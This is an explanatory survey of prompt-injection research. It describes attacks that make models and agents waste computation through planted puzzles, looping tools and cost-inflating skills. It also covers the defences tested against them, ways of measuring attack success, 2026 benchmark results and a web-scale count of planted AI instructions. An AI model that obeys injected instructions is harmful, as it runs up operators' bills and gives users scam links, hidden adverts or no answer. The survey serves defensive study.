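Kumar and colleagues planted demanding problems in material that a model would read while answering a user's question. The planted text also gave the model a reason to solve the problem and to keep the solution out of its answer. They searched for problems that made models reason at length, and found that a problem's difficulty for people was a poor predictor of this. Models used fewer reasoning tokens on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad than on Sudoku puzzles.

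The main test covered nine models and three datasets. FreshQA pairs factual questions with long Wikipedia pages, SQuAD has questions about short Wikipedia passages, and MuSR has stories that require several steps of reasoning, such as murder mysteries. OpenAI's o1 had the largest average increases on FreshQA (13-fold) and SQuAD (46-fold), and o4-mini had the largest on MuSR (12-fold on one of its three tasks). The smallest increases were 3-fold on FreshQA and 13-fold on SQuAD, and one model's average hardly changed on one MuSR task.

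The results for o1 show why the factors vary so much.

| Questions | Reasoning tokens without the attack | With the attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 |
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 |
| MuSR, finding objects | 720 | 7,320 | 10 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 |

The planted problem added between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens, whatever the question was. The factor was highest on SQuAD because those questions normally needed so little reasoning. The number of extra tokens is therefore more useful than the factor for estimating an operator's bill.

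Factual answers mostly stayed correct. The accuracy of o1 stayed at 100 per cent on SQuAD and rose from 91 to 95 per cent on FreshQA. Results on MuSR were less consistent. Claude 3.7's accuracy, for example, fell from 80 to 66 per cent on the murder mysteries, although some of that drop could be chance because each task had 50 questions.

The researchers also planted problems in files that coding agents read. They report an increase of up to 17 times in their abstract, but the highest average in their results is 12.7 times, for OpenCode. The highest increases were 4.3 times for OpenAI's Codex and 2.8 times for Anthropic's Claude Code. All the finished programs passed their tests.

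Kumar and colleagues conclude that Claude Code was the most robust of the three because its reasoning barely increased when the problem was in ordinary code. But its output tokens more than doubled in the same test, from 2,495 to 5,314. The agents often wrote extra programs to solve the planted problem, so counting only reasoning tokens understates the added computation.

Newer models may waste more tokens. Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. The researchers interpret this as greater vulnerability, but they don't report how many tokens Fable 5 uses without the attack, so its amplification factor is unknown.

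### An invented bill

Suppose an operator handles 100,000 requests a month, each using 1,000 reasoning tokens, at an invented price of $10 per million tokens. The month's 100 million reasoning tokens would cost $1,000. If an attack multiplied the reasoning for every request by 46, the bill would be $46,000.

An attacker would rarely affect every request, because the application has to retrieve the planted text and the model has to act on it. If B is the normal bill and f is the share of requests affected, the new bill is

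B × (1 + f × (A − 1))

If the attack affects 1 per cent of requests, the bill rises from $1,000 to $1,450. Even that estimate is probably too high, because the factor of 46 came from questions that normally needed 160 reasoning tokens, while these need 1,000. The o1 results suggest that each affected request would use about 7,500 tokens. The bill would then be $7,500 if the attack reached every request and $1,065 if it reached 1 per cent. The operator would probably not notice the extra $65.

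### Tools that keep the agent working

Zhou and colleagues (January 2026) studied tools that agents use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. They altered only the text that a tool showed the agent. The altered tool required several rounds of long messages before it returned the genuine result.

They tested six models on two sets of tasks. Mistral Large's average output grew the most, by a factor of 658, from 87 to 57,255 tokens. Seed-32B's grew the least, by a factor of 65.5, although its output under attack was higher, at 85,037 tokens. As with o1, the difference comes from how little Mistral Large wrote before the attack. The 658 is a ratio of output tokens and leaves out the price of input, although the abstract describes it as an increase in cost.

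Most tasks still succeeded under attack. Llama-3.3-70B completed 96.2 per cent of one set, compared with 98.1 per cent normally, though the other models' completion rates fell further. At their peak, attacked conversations filled 35 to 74 per cent of the processor memory set aside for conversations, compared with less than 1 per cent normally, and other users' requests on the same machine ran at about half their usual speed.

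The experiments used a simulated agent and tasks that needed only one tool. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues instead installed their malicious skill in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and paid for real models. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported a 6- to 7-fold increase. The revised version reports that median input rose by a factor of 2.74 to 16.4 across three models and three attack strengths. At list prices, the cost of a Gemini 2.5 Pro request rose from 1.9 to 28.6 cents, a factor of 14.8.

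These factors are much smaller than 658, partly because a normal OpenClaw request already used between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens. The Gemini and DeepSeek agents also wrote short programs to produce the long messages that the skill required, instead of generating every token themselves. This kept their output low, but their software still had to send the growing history back to the model at each step.

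The list prices do not include discounts for repeated input, which made up about 91 per cent of Gemini's input in both the normal requests and the strongest attack. The actual bills would have been lower, although the factor by which the attack raised them might have been similar. The normal requests were comparable to the attacked ones but did not follow the same steps, so the factors are only a rough guide to how much the skill raised the cost.

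In the strongest test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the user's cost rose from about $0.19 to $1.01, and the agent failed to return the right result. A study that counted only successful attacks would have missed this case.

### Paying again for old results

The attacker in *Persistent Billable State* (September 2026) controls the results of a tool that the operator has already connected, perhaps after breaking into the company that runs it. The tool's name and description stay the same, so a check of approved tools would find no change.

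A small test of eight sessions shows how the charges repeat. In one session, the researchers added 400 tokens of useless text to the first result only, and each of the three later calls contained about 404 extra tokens. In another, they added the text to every result, and the extra input grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens. All eight sessions completed the task.

In the larger experiment, Zhang and colleagues divided all the input in a session by the input of its first call. A normal session with many calls also has a high ratio, so the ratio is not an amplification factor in the usual sense. One normal GPT-4o session reached 208.7. The highest ratio, 14,293, came from one attacked session with Mistral Large, and the median for that model and attack was 4,337.

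The 69 attacked sessions with known prices cost an average of 82 cents and at most $3.40, while nine normal sessions cost an average of 1.4 cents. However, the normal sessions had a different task. The attack was expensive mainly when it kept the session going. When the researchers compared sessions of exactly four calls, the attacked ones cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as normal ones. This fits the formula for total input, since repeated charges build up little over four calls.

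A long web page could cause some of the same cost, because an agent may keep the page in its prompt for later steps. But an attacker who controls only that page would need the agent to return to it or follow a link to add more text.

### A customer who never lets the agent finish

In *OverServe* (November 2026), the attacker is a customer of a business service that charges a flat price and pays for the agent's work. The customer supplies a tool that reports whether a background job has finished, then asks the agent to confirm completion before it stops. If other updates keep arriving, the job never finishes and the agent keeps checking.

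Each report from the tool is true, which makes the attack hard to find by inspecting the tool. Five commercial or open-source scanners raised no alerts on any of the 22 tools that Yu and colleagues tested. The tool did nothing harmful without the matching request, and the agent stopped normally when no updates were waiting.

The largest increase was 93.88-fold, for Claude Sonnet 5 on a set of tasks involving everyday apps, where requests to those apps rose from 29 to about 2,720. The geometric mean increase was 10.3-fold across five sets of business tasks and four models. In a separate comparison, the median increase in tokens was 8.7-fold. The researchers didn't measure the bill, and they simulated the unfinished jobs.

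Many runs ended only because they reached a step limit, so the factor depended on the limit the researchers had set. On one task, Qwen3.8-27B made 10 times as many tool calls with a limit of 40 steps and 40 times as many with a limit of 200. A higher limit would presumably have raised the factor further.

### Budgets for each task

Agents can get stuck in loops without an attacker, so developers already have ways to stop them. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists limits on steps, time, retries and spending, and notes that common agent software includes some of them. A limit helps only if it covers the particular loop. A limit on failed attempts would not stop the *OverServe* agent, because every check succeeds.

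Zhou and colleagues tested limits on the total tokens and tool calls in a session. The limits capped the cost of an attack but did not prevent it, and attacks tended to use up whatever the limits allowed. Monitors that read the whole conversation flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the attacked sessions because the messages looked like part of the task.

Before each new call to the model, Zhang and colleagues' software checked limits on the size of the prompt, its growth since the last call, the number of tool calls and the money spent. Together, these four limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that the researchers replayed. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, but the limits also stopped 23 of 25 live attacks, and the provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

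The growth check was the first to catch most attacks and raised only 2 false alarms in 1,050 normal runs. The limit on tool calls was much less practical. Its middle setting allowed five consecutive steps with tool calls and interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps. The researchers then changed the limit to act only if the prompt was also growing suspiciously, which removed those interruptions. The spending limit still stopped 7 of the 60 tasks.

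They also compared two ways to set a spending limit, using 24 long tasks. With a fixed limit of 10 cents, the agent completed 13. When the limit could rise to 16 cents as the agent made verified progress, it completed 22. The second limit allowed more spending, so the result doesn't show that checking progress caused the improvement. All nine tasks that the fixed limit interrupted were 90 per cent complete, so the operator paid for most of the work and the user got no finished result.

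An application can warn an agent that it is nearing its step limit, then make it answer when it reaches the limit. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) tested this on 217 questions on which agents were prone to loop, with no attacker involved. The warnings began after the agent had used 65 per cent of its steps. Every run ended with an answer, and the warnings reduced average use from 47,500 to 42,000 tokens. At best, 43.8 per cent of the answers were right, so users should know when an answer was forced.

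Where the operator sets a spending limit also matters. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets, warns that other software can bypass a limit inside the agent's own code. For an operator with a single Amazon account, it recommends a limit that Amazon enforces by cutting off access. The catalogue includes only agents that exceeded their budgets, so it can't show how often this happens.

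### Removing the cause

Deleting old tool results would prevent repeated charges, but agents often need them. Zhang and colleagues tested agents with two providers. With each provider, agents whose earlier results had been deleted completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on those results. When short summaries of the facts replaced the results, agents completed 10 tasks with one provider and 11 with the other. On a separate group of tasks, keeping the full results cost 21 to 36 per cent more than deleting or summarising them. Summaries therefore save some money without much loss, though an agent may later need a detail that the summary left out.

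Harmful loops are similarly hard to detect, because an agent that checks a job every few minutes may be doing what the user asked. In one *OverServe* test, the tool reported only updates that were already waiting when the agent first called it. The agent stopped by itself after a median of 22 tool calls, instead of continuing to the limit of 40. A service could require customers' tools to work this way, and honest customers would probably lose little.

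Kumar and colleagues tested defences against planted problems that make a model reason needlessly. Three filters for malicious prompts failed to flag the problems. Having another model remove irrelevant text beforehand gave mixed results. When the planted text was general enough to use on any page, reasoning stayed at about 6 times normal and accuracy fell to zero. When it was written to fit a particular page, the extra reasoning disappeared, but accuracy fell from 60 per cent to 30 or 40 (the paper gives both figures). Rewording the text before the main model read it worked better, with reasoning at 0.5 to 1.5 times normal and accuracy at 40 to 50 per cent.

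Lower reasoning settings reduced the waste but did not prevent it. The attack raised o1's reasoning tokens from 350 to 4,940 on its lowest setting and from 810 to 10,180 on its highest. The researchers suggest using only the user's question to decide how much reasoning to allow, since the attacker can't change the question. A question about baking time would be allowed little reasoning, whatever the comments under the recipe contained. They didn't test this, and it would work badly when a short question refers to a difficult document.

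A limit on each task also doesn't cap total spending. If 100,000 attacked requests each used a 10-cent allowance, the operator would still pay $10,000. A daily limit for the whole application would cap the total, but once an attacker had used it up, the cook and everyone else would get no answer until the next day.

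## What counts as a successful injection

An amplification factor shows how much computation an attack wasted. For links, adverts and refusals, researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR) instead, which is the share of trials in which the attacker achieves the aim, by whatever test the study sets. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for agents, defines it as

ASR = (100 / n) × (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n)

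where n is the number of trials and s_i is 1 if trial i succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Studies can use this formula and still measure different things. One study might count every question about banana bread as a trial, even when the chatbot never fetched the planted comment. *LongPIBench* (2026), which tests injections in long prompts, instead counts only inputs that already contain the planted text.

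### Retrieval times compliance

As with the banana joke, the rate for an application that searches for its documents has two parts, which multiply:

ASR = r × c

An injection's success rate depends on how often the application fetches the poisoned document and how often the model then follows the injected instructions. A success rate of 20 per cent could mean that the retriever finds the document for one question in five and the model always follows the instructions, or that the retriever always finds it and the model follows them one time in five. The operator would need to work on the document collection in the first case and on the model in the second.

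The formula assumes that the outcome never happens without the attack. This is safe for a scam link, because a model is very unlikely to produce the same address by chance, but it is wrong for many adverts and refusals, since applications also recommend products and leave questions unanswered when nobody has attacked them. If b is how often the outcome occurs without the instruction, then

Observed rate = r × c + (1 − r) × b

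Suppose a chatbot recommends a shop's loaf tin in 30 per cent of answers without reading the shop's instruction, and in 60 per cent after reading it. If it reads the instruction for 20 per cent of questions, it recommends the tin in 36 per cent of answers overall. The instruction accounts for only 6 of those 36 percentage points.

Some studies report a baseline, which is how often a model meets the attacker's goal without an injection. In a paper-review task in *LongPIBench*, one model's rate rose from 3 per cent without an injection to 100 per cent with one, so the baseline hardly matters there. It matters much more for the camera that Nestaas and colleagues invented, because Bing often recommended it even without an injection.

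### Three aims, ten positions and six levels of insistence

Clop and Teglia's 2024 study is a useful example of how to separate compliance from retrieval, because they measured each on its own before combining them. They tested Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, which are small, old models, so the rates they reported are now mainly of historical interest.

The researchers first tested whether the model complied with an injected instruction to add a link, advertise a food delivery service with a discount code, or ignore the question and reply with a fixed message about a technical outage. For each question, the retriever fetched nine genuine documents, and the researchers inserted the instruction at each of the ten possible positions among them. They also wrote each instruction at six levels of insistence, from a plain request to an urgent demand. They took 100 questions from each of three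 standard collections.

This gave 60 combinations of position and insistence for each model. The researchers averaged each combination over the three aims and three collections. Llama-3 followed the injected instructions most often, with a peak rate of 0.91, while Vicuna's peak was 0.27. An attacker can choose the wording but usually not the position, so a typical attack would have done worse than these peaks.

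The models followed the instruction more often when it came earlier in the list. Retrievers usually put the closest match first, so a document that closely matches the question is more likely to be retrieved, and the model is more likely to follow its instruction. More insistence helped only up to a point. The third to fifth levels of insistence worked best in first position, and gentler wording worked slightly better further down the list. Clop and Teglia chose the levels by hand and warn that the steps between them are not equal.

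### Planted documents and a tampered retriever

The researchers then tested two ways to get a poisoned document to the model. One was to plant a small set of documents on the target topic. The other was to tamper with the examples a developer uses to train the retriever, so that it learns to fetch one poisoned document for any question on that topic.

They used the link for questions about Alzheimer's disease and the advert for questions about nutrition, and left out the outage message. The two collections were NFCorpus, with 3,633 medical documents, and HotpotQA, with more than 5 million on general subjects. The table shows how often at least one poisoned document was fetched.

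| Topic and collection | Planted documents, 5 fetched | Planted documents, 20 fetched | Tampered retriever, 5 fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, NFCorpus | 86% | 99% | 100% |
| Alzheimer's, HotpotQA | 61% | 91% | 99% |
| Nutrition, NFCorpus | 25% | 46% | 97% |
| Nutrition, HotpotQA | 25% | 44% | 99% |

Planted documents did much better on Alzheimer's disease than on nutrition, probably because nearly every question about Alzheimer's contains the same distinctive word. Nutrition covers many subjects that share no single word, so a few documents can't match them all. The size of the collection made almost no difference for nutrition.

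The tampered retriever was far more reliable, but the attacker has to persuade a developer to train on the tampered data. The developer would have little reason to suspect anything. On ordinary NFCorpus questions, the top result was relevant 48 per cent of the time before training, 52 per cent after training on untampered data, and 51 or 52 per cent after training on tampered data.

Llama-3 and Mistral included the attacker's link or code in 91 to 100 per cent of answers when they used a tampered retriever. When the attacker planted documents instead, the advert appeared in 15 to 44 per cent of answers across all three models.

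### Where an attack fails

Clop and Teglia published retrieval rates and overall success rates for planted documents and questions about Alzheimer's disease. Dividing the overall success rate by the retrieval rate gives the implied compliance rate.

| Model and collection | Documents fetched | Retrieval rate | Overall success | Implied compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, NFCorpus | 5 | 86% | 32% | 37% |
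| Vicuna, NFCorpus | 10 | 95% | 19% | 20% |
| Llama-3, NFCorpus | 5 | 86% | 86% | 100% |
| Llama-3, NFCorpus | 10 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Vicuna, HotpotQA | 5 | 61% | 37% | 61% |
| Vicuna, HotpotQA | 10 | 78% | 39% | 50% |
| Vicuna, HotpotQA | 20 | 91% | 27% | 30% |

When the application fetched more documents, it was more likely to fetch a poisoned one, but Vicuna was less likely to follow the injected instruction. The researchers had expected this drop, because extra genuine documents can dilute the instruction. On HotpotQA, both effects were large between five and ten documents but almost cancelled out, so the overall success rate hardly changed. Llama-3 followed the instruction just as reliably with ten documents as with five. Fetching more documents would therefore have protected users of Vicuna on NFCorpus but put users of Llama-3 at greater risk.

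The implied rates are approximate. The application may have fetched several planted documents at once, so the rates measure how often Vicuna followed at least one planted instruction, not how often it followed each one. The test with the tampered retriever avoids this problem because it used a single poisoned document, which the retriever fetched for every Alzheimer's question in NFCorpus. The injection's success rate on Vicuna still fell from 75 per cent with three retrieved documents to 35 per cent with five and 17 per cent with ten. Because the poisoned document was always retrieved, the whole fall came from Vicuna following its instruction less often.

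Separating retrieval from compliance also changes how the aims compare. With five documents from NFCorpus, planted documents made Vicuna show the link in 32 per cent of answers and the advert in 18 per cent. The advert appeared less often because the retriever fetched a document containing it for just 25 per cent of nutrition questions. When a planted document was retrieved, the implied compliance rate was 72 per cent for the advert and 37 per cent for the link.

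Success rates for the link and the advert were higher in these tests than in the first experiment. Clop and Teglia suggest that relevance was the reason, since the injected text now described the link as being about Alzheimer's disease, and a healthy food service suits a question about nutrition. This is plausible, but the tests also differed in the number and position of the poisoned documents. Researchers could isolate the effect of relevance by putting the same advert in the same position for nutrition questions and for unrelated ones. If relevance does raise success rates, it would help the attacker in two ways, because users are also less likely to find a relevant advert odd.

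### Obedience is not harm

Clop and Teglia count an injection as successful if the attacker's text appears in the answer. This measures whether the model followed the injected instruction, not whether the answer caused harm. A program can run the test quickly, and two researchers applying it to the same answer will always get the same result.

However, the test can count a warning as a successful attack. Suppose a chatbot tells the cook that a comment under the recipe contains a suspicious link, and quotes the address so that the cook can avoid it. The program would record a success for the attacker, although the chatbot did what the operator would want. Old, small models probably gave few such warnings, but a newer model that recognises injections may give many, and its score would then overstate how often it obeys them.

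The program can also miss successful injections. A chatbot might praise the food service but leave out the code, or refuse to answer without using the attacker's wording. The program would count both as failures, although the first response recommends the seller's service and the second leaves the user without an answer.

A model can judge these cases by reading the whole answer, but its verdicts depend on how it interprets success. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, scored attacks with both a model judge and a rule-based check. The judge counted 19.6 per cent of attacks as successful, compared with 15.4 per cent for the rule-based check. The judge may have caught attacks that the rules missed, or it may have counted some failed attacks as successes. To find out which, people would have to read a sample of the cases where the two methods disagreed.

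Judges' mistakes matter most when attacks rarely work. Suppose a judge catches every real success but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of failures. If the true success rate is 50 per cent, the measured rate is 51 per cent, which is close to correct. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the measured rate is about 3 per cent, and most of the flagged attacks actually failed.

In the public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and also met a test of concealment. That standard suits data theft, which works best when the user notices nothing. It suits links and adverts less well, because the user has to see them. For those, the attacker needs to hide the reason for the link or advert, and a researcher would have to check whether the answer reveals that an outsider asked for it.

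It also helps to record whether the user's task succeeded. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang and colleagues attacked five models by interfering with the user's task, and measured both attack success and task completion. DeepSeek V3.1 met the attacker's aim in 23.2 per cent of cases and completed the user's task in 79.5 per cent. If both figures cover the same runs, the agent sometimes did both, because the total exceeds 100 per cent. An operator who checked only for completed tasks would have missed those attacks.

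### What an average can hide

Vicuna's peak of 0.27 was an average over three aims. The model could have followed each kind of instruction about 27 per cent of the time, or followed one kind 81 per cent of the time and the others never. An operator worried about scam links would need the rate for links alone.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found such gaps when it tested injections against five models that produce compliance documents. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest average attack success rate, at 10.7 per cent. Override attacks never worked on it, and attacks in three other categories worked at most 5 per cent of the time, but attacks that the study classes as falsification worked in 45 per cent of trials. GPT-4o resisted 70 per cent of override attacks and none of the falsification attacks.

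The average also depends on where the researchers put the instruction. In *LivePI*, instructions in a group chat succeeded against all five models every time, while those in emails succeeded in 2 to 20 per cent of cases. Instructions reached through links to code repositories succeeded in all four trials on four of the models, and in two of four on Claude Opus 4.6. A benchmark with more emails and fewer group chats would give the same models a much better score. The researchers attribute the group-chat result at least partly to how the agent's software handles chat messages, so a better model might not fix it.

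### One attempt or two hundred

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt had the same chance p of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which attackers planted instructions for an agent that controlled a computer screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time. The formula would predict more than 99 per cent after only 24 attempts. The rate was probably lower because some scenarios were easy to attack and in others every attempt failed.

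The right measure of success depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants an agent to make one large payment needs to succeed only once, so the better measure is the chance that at least one of many attempts works. A seller who plants an advert wants as many shoppers as possible to see it, so the success rate per attempt matters more. If 50,000 shoppers' chatbots read the page and 0.1 per cent follow the injected instruction, 50 shoppers see the advert, which may not be worth the seller's effort.

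That calculation can understate the risk, because benchmarks average over many attacks. An average of 0.1 per cent might mean that every attack works once in a thousand tries, or that one attack in a thousand works nearly every time. A seller who found the reliable one could put it on every page. Attacks can also carry over between models. In the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, attacks that had succeeded against the most resistant models worked on others 44 to 81 per cent of the time. Attacks on the weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones.

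### Which aims the benchmarks cover

The most widely reported results for 2026 models come from a benchmark that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, developed from its public competitions. In the competition above, 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent across the models. Attackers could see the whole conversation, which a person who plants text on a web page normally can't.

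Gray Swan then selected attacks that worked on several models and used them to test other models. According to Anthropic, the aims are data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unauthorised payments. A payment scam like the $3 licence key would fit these aims, but an inserted link, a covert advert, a refusal or wasted computation would not.

Parts of other benchmarks come closer to these aims. *AgentWatcher*, for example, covers links, promotion and refusals. The paper-review task in *LongPIBench* resembles the case of the job applicant's hidden praise, since in both a model assesses a document whose author may want to influence the verdict. An instruction to prefer one loaf tin changes the user's task without replacing it. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks of this kind, which succeeded in 11.1 per cent of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant of their five models.

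### How well models from 2026 resist

The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded on the Gray Swan benchmark. It covers models whose developers published results in September 2026 and some models those developers used for comparison. The figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report released with the model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

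| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

On a single attempt, the attack success rate was 0.1 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 0.4 per cent for Opus 5. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 involved an agent that controlled a screen. Over 15 attempts, the success rate was 4.1 per cent for screen control, 0.3 per cent for coding and zero for other tool use.

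Small differences in the table mean little. Anthropic used 1,804 attacks and OpenAI 1,810, and the companies had different safeguards switched on. Models that took part in the competitions also tend to do worse, because people designed attacks specifically for them, so Anthropic left them out of its report. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is probably too large for these factors to explain.

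Testing a model against a fixed list of attacks shows how it handles known tricks, but Anthropic warns that the results can be falsely reassuring. Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained the latest version on the same 40 coding scenarios it would attack, then gave it 200 attempts at each. Without the safeguards designed for injections, 90.93 per cent of its attempts succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 0.4 per cent of single attempts on the fixed benchmark. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87 per cent of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, since real attackers rarely know the exact task in advance or get 200 tries without anyone noticing.

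The result for Fable 5.1 partly reflects another model, because when a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened for about 64 per cent of requests in the latest Shade coding test. Attacks succeeded only against Opus 4.8, with no successes in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. When an event never occurs in n independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of its rate at about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, which here is about 0.1 per cent. But the attempts were not really independent, and the filter may have passed the hardest cases to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1's own resistance could be lower than this suggests. The combined rate is the relevant one for users, since they get answers from both models.

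OpenAI also ran internal tests with GPT-Red, its automated attacker. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect injections, compared with 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, so its models may be better prepared for this attacker than for others. The company dropped two older injection tests because recent models nearly always passed them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks, far less often than on indirect ones. The article adds that these percentages are shares of test attempts, not the chance of a breach in ordinary use.

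None of these figures gives a success rate for an inserted link, an advert or a refusal. Developers have strong reasons to train models against data theft and unauthorised payments, and a request to mention a loaf tin looks much less like an attack. The gap between 0 and 45 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 shows that a model can resist one kind of instruction very well and another poorly. The success of Li and colleagues' refusal attack against GPT-5.2 is also a reason for caution, although GPT-5.2 is an older model. In Anthropic's browser tests, the attacks that still worked were all in scenarios the company rated low in severity. A hidden advert for an ordinary product would probably get the same rating.

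## How often such instructions appear on the web, and for what ends

Benchmarks measure how often a model follows a planted instruction, but users are at risk only if someone has planted one in a page their chatbot reads. Several groups have searched the public web for such instructions. In the most detailed count, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found 15,387 instructions for AI systems. Few are meant to sell or steal anything, and many seem to come from site owners who want AI systems to leave their pages alone.

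### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

The main source was Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes monthly snapshots of the web. Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot, which covered 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They gathered phrases typical of prompt injection from research papers and attack reports, then swapped in synonyms to produce 3,963 search phrases.

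The search produced 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, but more than half were harmless. Tutorials, news articles and software documentation about prompt injection contain the same phrases as real injections. Removing the harmless matches left 12,075 instructions.

They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. Both can reach servers that no web page links to, which Common Crawl tends to miss.

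Two reviewers grouped matches that shared a phrase, surrounding text and position, and often labelled a whole group at once instead of reading each match separately. They also accepted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information a server sends with a page. Such phrases have no normal use in a header, so this rule is probably safe, but 7,887 of the 15,387 instructions depend on it.

### About eight pages per million

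Only the Common Crawl part can show how common the instructions are. From Censys and Shodan, the researchers took just the pages that matched their phrases, so there is no total to compare those pages with. In Common Crawl, the instructions appeared on 9,676 pages:

9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 per million

A chatbot that read 20 random pages for each question would encounter an instruction in about one question in 6,200, but real applications don't choose pages at random. Instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and much more common on sites ranked below 100,000. Job listings, shopping and web hosting had high rates even among fairly popular sites, while banking and air travel had low rates. The cook's question about loaf tins is probably riskier than average because it leads to shopping sites.

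The 9,676 pages belonged to only 285 sites, an average of 34 pages each. One site owner can put the same text on hundreds of pages. Of the ten most widespread templates (groups of instructions with nearly the same wording), four each appeared on only one site. Those four accounted for 2,811 instructions, or 18 per cent of the total from all three sources.

Site operators had planted 80.6 per cent of the instructions in Common Crawl. Another 17.6 per cent were in material that a site publishes for others, such as job adverts. Comments and forum posts contained only 220, or 1.8 per cent.

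The instructions tend to stay up for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for older copies of the affected pages and found an instruction in 66 per cent of the copies from a year earlier and 93 per cent of those from three months earlier. But when they reopened pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions they had found in ordinary page elements were gone, for example because a job advert had closed.

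### What the instructions ask for

The researchers labelled each instruction by its apparent purpose, using all three sources.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
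| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain data | 13 | 10 |

These numbers add up to 20,249 because one instruction can have several labels. The overlap matters most in the first two rows, which together list 3,659 sites. The whole collection has only 2,042, so at least 1,617 sites must appear in both rows. On those sites, the owner may well be using disruption to protect the content. One published example contains an instruction to produce meaningless output, followed by terms for anyone who trains a model on the site.

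The labels don't match the four aims of harmful output injection, but the templates give a rough idea of each.

One template tries to exhaust computing resources by telling the model to repeat a fixed text endlessly. It had 1,023 copies on 1,018 sites. Since only 285 sites in the study came from Common Crawl, at least 733 of the 1,018 must have come from Censys or Shodan. One operator with many servers or a default setting in shared software could produce this pattern, but Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination. An ordinary cap on answer length would limit the waste.

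Some templates are meant to make the model refuse. An instruction to stop with an error had 1,181 copies on five sites, and a statement that the model has no permission to use the content had 326 copies on 15 sites. The most common template, with 3,504 copies on 373 sites, is a request for random numbers. It isn't an instruction to refuse, but a user who wanted a summary still wouldn't get one if the model followed it.

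**Inserted links.** One template, found 1,262 times across 359 pages of a single site, tells the model to send the user to another web domain. The total for the reputation category is too small to include all of these copies as well as those from the site, described below, that demands to be cited, so the researchers must have put at least some of them in another category. That was probably "no clear purpose", since their description of that group mentions redirection. The published counts don't show whether the other domain was a scam.

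Of the 1,521 instructions about reputation, 1,040 promoted content or products, on 35 sites. The label for demands that the model cite a particular source covered 542 instructions, 541 of them on one site. Demands for positive reviews were spread more widely, with 502 instructions across 85 sites. Only 48 instructions promoted a job applicant.

Only 13 of the instructions request data, yet the developers' benchmarks concentrate on data theft, destruction and payments. A chatbot that reads the open web is much more likely to encounter an instruction to produce nonsense or praise.

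### Testing the instructions on 13 models

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the instructions work. They picked 100 different instructions at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs, and the researchers checked every result by hand. The models followed the instructions in 81 runs, or 1.6 per cent.

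| What the model received | Obeyed | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, without formatting | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A structured snapshot of the page in a browser | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The server's whole response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers attribute these differences to the fact that most of the instructions are invisible to human visitors. A model that reads the page's code can detect that an instruction is not part of the visible article. Converting the page to plain text removes those clues, so the instruction looks like any other sentence. Many applications convert pages to plain text because it is short and takes little computation to process, so their developers may be making injections more effective without realising it.

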